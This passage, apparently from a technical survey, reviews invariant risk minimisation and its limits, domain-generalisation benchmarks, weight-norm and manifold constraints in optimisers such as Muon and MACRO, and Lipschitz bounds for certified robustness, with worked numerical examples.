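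*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this task to two bits, which makes the penalty easy to compute. The label, the digit's class and the colour are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. For the predictor c × colour, the derivative in the penalty is c(c − 0.6) in the first training environment and c(c − 0.8) in the second, so only c = 0 makes both zero. For c × digit, the derivative is c(c − 0.5) in both environments, so c = 0.5 incurs no penalty.

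The penalty affects which predictor is preferred only if the coefficient λ is large enough. At c = 0.7, the colour predictor has a total loss of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the digit predictor, and the colour predictor's squared derivatives add up to only 0.0098. The digit predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss only if λ exceeds about 24.

| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
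|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible predictor that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Compared with ordinary training, IRMv1's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower where colour was still informative and 50 points higher where the relationship between colour and label had reversed. But the comparison was biased in IRMv1's favour. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings using accuracy in the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

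The general argument for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) assumes that the causes of a label keep a stable relationship to it, that the training environments differ enough to expose features whose relationship to the label changes, and that a small penalty means one predictor works in every environment.

### Whether causes stay stable

Arjovsky and colleagues consider environments that can differ in anything except the average effect of the label's direct causes on the label. Across all such environments, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only those causes. In practice, that effect can differ too. For example, two hospitals might apply different thresholds when diagnosing a disease from the same kind of scan, and the best predictor would then need the hospital's identity as an input.

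*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies this situation and adds information about the environment to the features instead of removing it. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this approach was more accurate than ordinary training on the pooled data in most cases, though the gain was marginal for the largest pretrained models.

A predictor's loss can also vary between environments even when the relationship it uses is stable. Kamath and colleagues construct a task with two invariant predictors, each using a different input. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of the second varies between about 0.455 and 0.50. If the second has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

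### Whether the environments differ enough

IRM can detect a spurious feature only if that feature's relationship to the label varies across the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear networks that requires about d − r + d/r suitably different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 100 inputs and rank 10, that is 100 environments. They note that two were enough in their Coloured MNIST experiment.

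*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) finds that, for linear classifiers, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more than dₑ training environments, where dₑ is the number of features whose relationship to the label varies between environments. With dₑ or fewer, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the right one.

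With too few training environments, IRM can treat a combination of spurious features as invariant. Suppose there are two environments and two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1 around an average that depends on the label. For positive examples, the averages are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second, and for negative examples the signs are reversed. How well each feature predicts the label varies between environments, but the sum of the features averages 3 for positive examples in both, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant, but in a new environment with averages (−2, −1), that classifier is wrong almost every time. A third training environment with averages (1, 1) would exclude the sum, because its average there would be 2.

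The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports tests on Coloured MNIST with an added environment. When the added environment kept the usual link between colour and label, accuracy in the environment where that link was reversed stayed far below accuracy in the others. Most of this gap closed when the added environment also reversed the link.

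For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a network can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly without learning anything that transfers. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and every feature elsewhere. With 100 varying features, one version differs from the invariant predictor on only about four in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary network on nearly all inputs. If the spurious relationships are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong about 97% of the time.

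This proves that such a solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. On Coloured MNIST, gradient descent evidently found something better. Even so, a near-zero penalty is not evidence of good performance in distant environments. Training environments that covered every possibility would solve the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ordinary training should then work too.

### Whether the penalty captures the requirement

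The full requirement is that no other classifier on the same features does better in any environment. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. Using a version of the two-bit task with less label noise, Kamath and colleagues show that this is a much weaker condition. In their version, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and the colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

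| Environment | Ordinary training | Full requirement | IRMv1 as λ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The figures are losses, and always predicting zero would give 0.5. The penalised predictor does worse than the ordinary one in the test environment because it relies more on colour. Adding training environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the result. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the damage is to their confidence, not their accuracy.

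The failure was milder in neural networks trained on images with these noise levels. IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ordinary training. It did worse when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit task.

The exact constraint is also sensitive to random variation in the data. In another two-bit example, with three training environments, it selected a predictor that uses the digit. But when the noise levels were changed by at most 0.005, about as much as a finite sample might change them, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint. A moderate λ can tolerate such errors, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

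### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether such methods help when ordinary training receives equal care. Their benchmark, DomainBed, initially contained seven image datasets, each divided into several environments, or domains. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM. For each method, they held out one domain at a time and tried 20 random settings of the training options. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Except on the two digit datasets, they used a large pretrained image network and strong data augmentation.

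They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings: accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, accuracy on each training domain when it was left out of training in turn, and accuracy on the test domain itself. The third is unavailable in real applications.

| How settings were chosen | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
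|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Left-out training domain | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point, however its settings were chosen. IRM had a large advantage on Coloured MNIST only when its settings were chosen using the test domain. Choosing settings by accuracy in the training domains favours networks that use colour, and therefore settings under which the constraint has the least effect.

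Coloured MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the domain clearly changes the relationship between image and label. In the others, a photograph of a dog and a drawing of a dog have the same label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons. DomainBed's results are therefore strong evidence against using IRM by default, but weaker evidence about tasks with a known spurious feature.

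### Large pretrained models

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a model trained to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on five DomainBed datasets. They divided the test images by how closely CLIP associated each image with its correct label before fine-tuning. They did not test IRM, but they included CORAL, which makes the correlations among features match across domains.

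| Method | All images | Close match before fine-tuning | Weak match before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Making the features match across domains gave no benefit, and ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse. The most accurate single method, CLIPood, keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the original model. Preserving what the model had learned in pretraining helped more than removing differences between domains. But every method did much worse on images that CLIP had not learned well, so pretraining had not solved the problem of unfamiliar environments.

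Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes improves performance. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 70.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning, 74.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 79.0% with a method that merges models trained on different domains. How a model is fine-tuned can evidently matter more than whether the training is ordinary or invariant.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that applying older invariance methods directly to CLIP can make it forget what it learned in pretraining. Its method instead strengthens CLIP's ability to recognise the domain and separates that information from the part that assigns the class. The method beat existing fine-tuning methods on the datasets least like CLIP's training data and performed about the same on the others. This suggests that invariance can still help a large model if it applies only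 to the final decision.

### Environments chosen to expose a shortcut

The clearest recent success for IRM is in text classification. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They created spurious features in three ways on each of three datasets. For example, they inserted a word that usually matched the label in training, more often in one environment than in the other, and reversed the relationship in the test.

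IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked. The benefit tended to be larger when the training environments differed more, and IRMv1 reduced to ordinary training when they did not differ at all.

In a more realistic experiment, models classified biographies into two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. The person's gender matched the stereotype in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where models are more likely to use gender as a shortcut.

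In another test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews. "Morgan Freeman" usually appeared in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones.

| Method | Original reviews | Name agrees with the label | Name contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but reduced its accuracy on unaltered reviews by about four points. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5% but reduced the sensitivity by only about a fifth.

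These tests suit IRM unusually well because the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength varied. The fixed features and linear classifier also largely ruled out the kind of nonlinear solution that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on a language task in which IRM gave limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text and did better when they differed in a known bias. They leave fully fine-tuned language models to future research. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the choice of environments as the central question and adds that the features can collapse into ones that are invariant but uninformative.

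Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to reasoning in language models. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, construct groups of logically equivalent problems as environments, because existing datasets aren't divided this way. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that training on many kinds of incorrect reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, and proposes an IRM-based explanation that treats each type of error as an environment. The training included no invariance penalty, so this result does not test whether such a penalty helps.

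### New combinations of known attributes

Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of familiar attributes. A network trained only on yellow apples and green bananas, for example, may misclassify a green apple. Large and varied training data do not guarantee this ability. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that a greater variety of domains helps, but that including a domain in training does not always help CLIP recognise new classes within it.

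In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) address this with the network's structure instead of a penalty. They want each attribute's prediction to stay the same when other attributes change. Recolouring an object, for example, should not affect the prediction of its shape. Formally, they require fᵢ(gx) = fᵢ(x), where fᵢ is the output for attribute i and g is any transformation that changes only some other attribute.

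Their Attribute Invariant Networks process each attribute in three steps:

1. A small encoder, used only for that attribute, extracts features from the image.
2. A large middle network, shared by all attributes, processes those features.
3. A small output layer, again used only for that attribute, makes the prediction.

An error in predicting colour therefore never changes the shape encoder. In the experiments, only the first convolutional layer of a small network, ResNet-18, had a separate copy for each attribute. The experiments compared this design with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with a separate full network for each attribute. A prediction counted as correct only if every attribute was right.

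| Network | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute Invariant | 6.4–16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Fully separate | 300–600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

The Attribute Invariant Network was 23.4 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on new combinations, averaged over the study's six datasets. Fully separate networks were still clearly better on MPI3D and I-RAVEN.

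The method adds few parameters but much more computation, because the shared middle network has to run once for each attribute. With three to six attributes, a prediction takes roughly three to six times as much arithmetic as in the ordinary network. The comparison does not show how an ordinary network would perform with that much more compute.

The structure also does not guarantee the invariance in the definition. It controls which errors update each encoder, but the shape encoder still receives the whole image and can respond to colour, as Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also needs a label for every relevant attribute of each training image, which is easy to provide for the mostly synthetic scenes they used but much harder for ordinary photographs.

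## Holding weight matrices to a fixed norm or shape

Constraints on the size or shape of a weight matrix require no knowledge of the task, unlike symmetry and environment constraints, which restrict what the network computes. Designers use weight constraints mainly to make training faster and more stable, and recent studies have tested them on language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Singular values and the allowed sets

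A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and the stretching factors along them are its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25) maps (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), so its singular values are 2 and 0.5. The singular value decomposition factors any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where V contains the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the singular values.

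The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 2. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values, here 2.06.

*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of matrices with a fixed Frobenius norm, a fixed spectral norm, or rows or columns of fixed length. A manifold is a smooth surface, here in the space of all matrices. The Stiefel manifold is stricter than the other sets because it requires orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The last column of the table gives the example matrix's singular values after it moves to the nearest point in each set.

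| Allowed set | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius sphere | Frobenius norm is √2 | 1.37 and 0.34 |
| Spectral sphere | Largest singular value is 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Fixed column norms | Every column has length 1 | 1.37 and 0.34 |
| Stiefel manifold | WᵀW = I | 1 and 1 |

The Frobenius and column results agree only because the example's two columns have equal length. Moving a matrix exactly onto the spectral sphere requires a full decomposition, so An and colleagues instead divide the whole matrix by its spectral norm, which would give 1 and 0.25 here.

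Orthogonal weights have long been used in recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every step of a sequence. Over 50 steps, a singular value of 1.1 amplifies a signal about 117-fold, and one of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.5% of its original size. Orthogonal weights keep its size constant. In 2016 Salimans and Kingma introduced weight normalisation, which learns the length and direction of each weight vector separately. Miyato and colleagues later divided each matrix by its spectral norm to stabilise image generators. The normalised transformer nGPT, which Loshchilov and colleagues proposed in 2024, fixes the length of both its weight vectors and the vectors that pass through the network.

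### One constrained step

Take two weights W = (1, 0) that must keep length 1, and suppose the gradient is (2, −1). A constrained step has three parts:

1. Remove the part of the gradient that points off the allowed set. On a sphere this is the part parallel to W, so (0, −1) remains.
2. Move against what remains. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (1, 0.1).
3. Return to the set. Dividing by the new length gives (0.995, 0.100).

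The first operation is a projection onto the tangent space, which consists of the directions that stay on the set to first order. Plain projection skips this step, so it would move the weights to (0.8, 0.1) and rescale them to (0.992, 0.124). The weights would turn by 7.1 degrees instead of 5.7, because the parallel part of the gradient shortened them before the rescaling.

On the Stiefel manifold, differentiating QᵀQ = I shows that a tangent direction Δ must satisfy QᵀΔ + ΔᵀQ = 0. Projecting a gradient G onto these directions gives G − QP, where P is the average of QᵀG and its transpose. If Q is the identity and G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), then P has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), and the projected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This is a pure rotation, because the projection has removed the part of G that would stretch the matrix.

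### Muon and the 1/λ limit

Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ and sets all its singular values to 1, so the update is −ηUVᵀ, where η is the step size. If M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, an ordinary momentum step moves the weights 100 times as far in one direction as in the other, while Muon moves them equally far in both. Among all matrices of spectral norm 1, UVᵀ is the most closely aligned with M.

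Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2025) describes a faster method that suits graphics processors, the Newton–Schulz iteration. It repeatedly applies a polynomial with only odd powers, which changes the singular values but not U or V. A simple example replaces each singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. Repeating this step takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

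Because every update has spectral norm η, the limit of 1/λ that weight decay puts on each weight under Lion applies under Muon to the spectral norm. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, derive it from the largest norm w that can sustain itself when weight decay multiplies it by 1 − λη and the update adds η:

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which gives ληw = η, so w = 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, whatever the step size. With η = 0.02, a norm of 9 can grow to at most 9.002 in one step, while a norm of 12 must fall to 11.996 or below.

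The derivation assumes that the Newton–Schulz polynomial never exceeds 1. The derivation does not apply to AdamW, which limits the size of each entry in the update but not the update's spectral norm. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all 1 has a spectral norm of 1,000.

Designers can also combine Muon with an exact constraint. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* presents a version that keeps each matrix on the Stiefel manifold, and a framework for combining constraints across layers. Cesista describes each step as finding the tangent direction of spectral norm 1 that is most closely aligned with the gradient. This is harder than projecting the gradient onto the tangent space and then setting its singular values to 1, because the second operation can push the result out of the tangent space.

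### Why the norm of a matrix may not matter

If a normalisation layer rescales the output of a weight matrix W to a standard size, the loss is scale-invariant in W. That is, L(cW) = L(W) for any positive c, so the loss depends only on the direction of W. The norm still affects training, because an update ηu turns W by an angle of about η‖u‖/‖W‖.

Weight decay controls how fast the weights rotate. If successive updates u are unrelated to each other and perpendicular to W, the squared norm of W settles at about η‖u‖²/(2λ), where growth from the updates balances decay, and W rotates by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. With a learning rate η of 0.02 and weight decay λ of 0.1, that is 3.6 degrees. Under the same assumptions, a square matrix trained with Muon would have singular values of typical size 0.32, far below the limit of 10. Momentum makes successive updates more alike, which increases the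 typical singular value.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this indirect control with an exact constraint called Hyperball. Hyperball rescales each weight matrix's update to norm ηR, where R is the matrix's initial Frobenius norm, and then rescales the updated matrix to norm R. Each step therefore rotates the weights by an angle of about η from the start of training. The constraint need not exclude any function, because the normalisation layers have trainable scale factors. Multiplying a weight matrix by c and dividing those factors by c leaves the network's output unchanged.

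Wen and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters in the style of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models. At that size, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more text to match Muon with Hyperball (MuonH), but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. An 8-billion-parameter MuonH model finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW. That comparison combines the effects of the constraint and of Muon, and the researchers chose the training options for both models by hand.

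The constraint also made tuning easier. When the number of layers rose from 4 to 512, the best learning rate (the step size η) varied by a factor of 1.4 with MuonH and about 4 with Muon and weight decay. A learning rate tuned on a small model is therefore more likely to work well on a large one.

### The MACRO experiments

An and colleagues studied what such constraints do during training, using an optimiser called MACRO. MACRO projects the momentum onto the tangent space, sets its singular values to 1 as Muon does, and rescales the result to match the radius. It then uses this update to move the weights and returns them to the allowed set. They tested it mainly on the Frobenius and spectral spheres because fixed row or column norms gave higher losses in an early comparison.

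The constraint's effect overlaps with that of normalisation layers. When An and colleagues chose a larger radius, the network learned smaller scale factors in those layers. This offset the change, so performance depended little on the radius. In a 600-million-parameter model on the Frobenius sphere, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) stayed between 15.30 and 15.33 when the radius varied fivefold.

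They then removed the trainable normalisation layers from a 330-million-parameter model and tried five learning rates.

| Optimiser | Best held-out loss | Loss at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.813 | Diverged |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 2.758 | 2.781 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 2.739 | 2.819 |

The constraints clearly made training more stable, but the comparison with Muon gave MACRO an advantage. Muon ran without weight decay, so nothing controlled its weight norms, while An and colleagues tried nine radii for MACRO. The model also kept several normalisation steps without trainable factors, including one inside each block's layer of neurons. When they replaced that layer with the standard version, MACRO on the spectral sphere diverged at every radius they tried. A norm constraint can replace some normalisation, but here it did not replace all of it.

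Weight decay became unnecessary with MACRO and MuonH. Adding it changed the loss of a 330-million-parameter model by at most 0.001 at each of three learning rates. On the Frobenius sphere, this is because multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ and then restoring their norm is the same as multiplying the step size by 1/(1 − ηλ). With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.1, the step grows by only 0.1%.

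#### Low-precision training

An and colleagues saw the largest benefit when they stored the weights, gradients and optimiser state in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. Near 1.5, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.002 to a weight of 1.5 leaves it unchanged. In general, rounding erases updates below a threshold that varies between 1/510 and 1/256 of the weight.

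| Optimiser | Rise in loss, 240 million parameters | Rise in loss, 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.147 | 0.939 |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 0.032 | 0.048 |

Weight decay changes each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, which was so small that it was rounded away. Weight decay therefore no longer enforced the 1/λ limit, and Muon's weights kept growing. One matrix reached a norm of about 129, where Muon's updates were only about 0.2% of the weights and began to be rounded away too. MACRO avoids this because its updates are a fixed fraction of the weights, at least until the learning rate becomes very small near the end of training.

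These runs used a single random seed. They also omitted the usual remedies, such as stochastic rounding or a 32-bit copy of the weights, so the result does not show that Muon fails in ordinary low-precision training.

#### Standard models

With the standard architecture and full precision, the gains were much smaller. The table gives held-out perplexity, averaged over five seeds.

| Optimiser | 240 million | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
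|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH, Frobenius sphere | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MuonH, spectral sphere | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

MACRO's perplexity was lower than Muon's by 0.14, 0.08 and 0.14 on the Frobenius sphere and by 0.22, 0.07 and 0.09 on the spectral sphere. These margins, between 0.5% and 1.1% of the perplexity, exceed the variation between seeds, but better tuning of Muon removes much of the advantage. When An and colleagues tuned Muon's learning rate and weight decay together at 240 million parameters, its perplexity fell to 20.583, compared with 20.579 for MACRO on the Frobenius sphere and 20.502 on the spectral sphere.

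Training with MACRO on the Frobenius sphere took 1.6% longer than training with Muon. The constraint adds little training time and saves some tuning, which may be a better reason to use it than the difference in perplexity.

### Constraints that are too strict or too loose

Constraining a weight matrix to the Stiefel manifold fixes all its singular values at 1, so the layer can rotate its input but cannot amplify useful directions or suppress others. In a recurrent network, this prevents old information from fading from the state when it stops being relevant.

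Yi and Song (2026), in *ManifoldFlow*, relax the constraint by writing each matrix as

W = QS^(1/2),

where Q has orthonormal columns and S is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Since WᵀW = S, the eigenvalues of S are the squared singular values of W. Training updates Q on the Stiefel manifold and uses P, the part of the gradient that the Stiefel projection discards, to update S. In the earlier two-by-two example, this is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 3). ManifoldFlow also keeps the eigenvalues of S between two chosen limits, so the singular values can adapt without exploding or vanishing.

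Yi and Song report that ManifoldFlow consistently outperformed matched networks with fixed singular values on language, image and tabular tasks. The gains were largest in recurrent language models, where fixed singular values are especially restrictive.

The best constraint may also depend on the layer. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) compares the Stiefel constraint with a looser one, DGram, in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style language model. DGram keeps the columns perpendicular but lets their lengths vary.

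| Attention layers | Layers of neurons | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | No constraint | 3.3855 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.3679 |
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.3544 |
| DGram | Stiefel | Unstable |
| DGram | DGram | Unstable |

Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so they can grow quickly when the singular values of both matrices do. If one token's score exceeds every other score by at least Δ, the other T − 1 tokens together receive at most (T − 1)e^(−Δ) of the attention. With 1,024 tokens and Δ = 20, that is about two parts in a million. These shares of attention then barely respond to small changes in the scores, so the gradient through them almost vanishes. Layers of neurons tolerated larger singular values, possibly because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately.

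Yoshihara trained every combination with one seed and the same training options, and applied no weight decay to the constrained matrices. The difference of 0.0135 between the two stable constrained models could therefore change with more runs. The instability is stronger evidence because it occurred in both models with DGram attention and coincided with explosive growth in the singular values. Weight decay or a lower learning rate might still prevent it.

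### Constraining the connections between layers

Designers can also constrain how information passes between blocks. Hyper-connections widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and mix them with a learned matrix at every layer. These matrices multiply across layers, so small amplifications compound, as they do over the steps of a recurrent network.

*mHC* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that unconstrained hyper-connections improve performance but cause severe instability. To address this, it requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) lists the properties that make this work. Such matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1, their products are also doubly stochastic, and they preserve the average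 across streams.

For example, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns stream values of 4 and 2 into 3.4 and 2.6. The average is still 3, but the difference between the streams shrinks to 40% of what it was. Mixing this strongly at every layer would soon make the streams almost identical unless the blocks kept adding different information to them.

DeepSeek adopted the method in its V4 models, using an iterative procedure to bring each mixing matrix close to the allowed set (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). This adoption shows that the constraint is practical in a large production model, but not how much it contributes to the model's performance.

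### Better optimisation or better generalisation

The MACRO results show no reduction in the gap between training loss and held-out loss, so they give no evidence that the constraints improve generalisation. At 1.2 billion parameters, the Frobenius constraint lowered training loss by 0.014 and held-out loss by 0.011. At the two smaller sizes, neither MACRO constraint lowered held-out loss by more than it lowered training loss. The constrained models had lower held-out loss because they fitted the training text better.

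Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, prove a stronger result for scale-invariant networks. Suppose one optimiser keeps a matrix at norm R and another lets its norm vary, but the two matrices currently point in the same direction. They give the same loss, and their gradients differ only by a known factor. If both matrices then turn by the same angle in the same direction, they are parallel again. Ordinary Muon can therefore follow MuonH's path exactly if its gradients are rescaled appropriately and its step size η at every step satisfies

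η_H = η‖u‖/((1 − ηλ)‖W‖),

where η_H is MuonH's step size and u is the shared update. The fixed norm adds nothing that a suitable training schedule could not provide.

In a network without exact scale invariance, tuned Muon and MuonH both reached a loss of 3.238 when their learning rates fell to 10% of the peak. But Muon's weight norms changed during training, so its effective rate, the angle per step, fell to 4.7% of its peak on average. MuonH reached 3.221 when its rate also ended at 4.7%, and Muon matched that loss when Yuan and colleagues derived its schedule from the MuonH run. Muon then also computed its gradients at weights rescaled to the fixed norm, so the schedule was not the only change.

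Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, could largely reproduce Muon's loss curve with MuonH, or MuonH's with Muon, by changing only the learning rate. MuonH typically starts more slowly and overtakes Muon later, which they attribute to MuonH's larger effective steps early in training.

Theory gives some reason to hope that constraining norms improves generalisation. Yi and Song derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Reducing the norm of each of ten layers from 2 to 1 reduces this product from 1,024 to 1. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it assumes that activation functions never magnify differences between inputs. Normalisation layers can magnify them, and in a scale-invariant network, rescaling a weight matrix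 changes its norm but not the function the network computes.

For language-model pretraining, the evidence therefore suggests that norm constraints help by improving optimisation. It does not show whether they help when a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, where overfitting is a larger problem. Xiao and colleagues also note that they mainly measured pretraining loss, and that establishing whether the constraint improves generalisation would require a wider range of downstream tasks.

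## Bounding how sharply outputs respond to inputs

Limiting the spectral norm of every weight matrix can also limit how much the whole network's output changes when its input changes. A Lipschitz bound expresses this limit as a number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. With a small enough K, a designer can prove that no slight alteration of an image will change the network's answer, however cleverly an attacker chooses it.

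### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative. To change the answer, an attacker must move the score by at least |f(x)|. If f has Lipschitz constant K, changing the input by a distance r moves the score by at most Kr, so no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can succeed. For example, if the score is 3 and K is 2, the answer cannot change within a radius of 1.5. Computing this certificate takes only one run of the network.

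With several classes, the certified radius depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, instead of on a single score. If the vector of scores moves by a distance d, the gap between any two of its entries changes by at most √2 d, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 K.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. A common radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. In a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 brightness values, an attacker limited to this radius could change one value by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value by about two-thirds of a level.

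### Multiplying bounds across layers

If one layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together can stretch it by at most a factor of 6. The product of the layers' bounds is therefore a bound for the whole network. For a layer with ReLU activations, the bound is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, because ReLU never increases the difference between two values.

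The product of the layers' bounds grows quickly with depth. Twelve layers with a bound of 2 each give 2¹² = 4,096, so a score of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.00024.

The network may be much less sensitive than the product of its layers' bounds suggests. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their bounds is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the smallest valid bound is 1. With six such pairs, the product would be 4,096 and the smallest valid bound would still be 1.

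Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that finding the smallest valid bound is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. No known method is therefore fast in every case. Semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices, gives tighter bounds than the product, but the computation needed for the training method they base on it grows with the cube of the number of neurons. They also propose an approximation that uses random projections and needs less computation.

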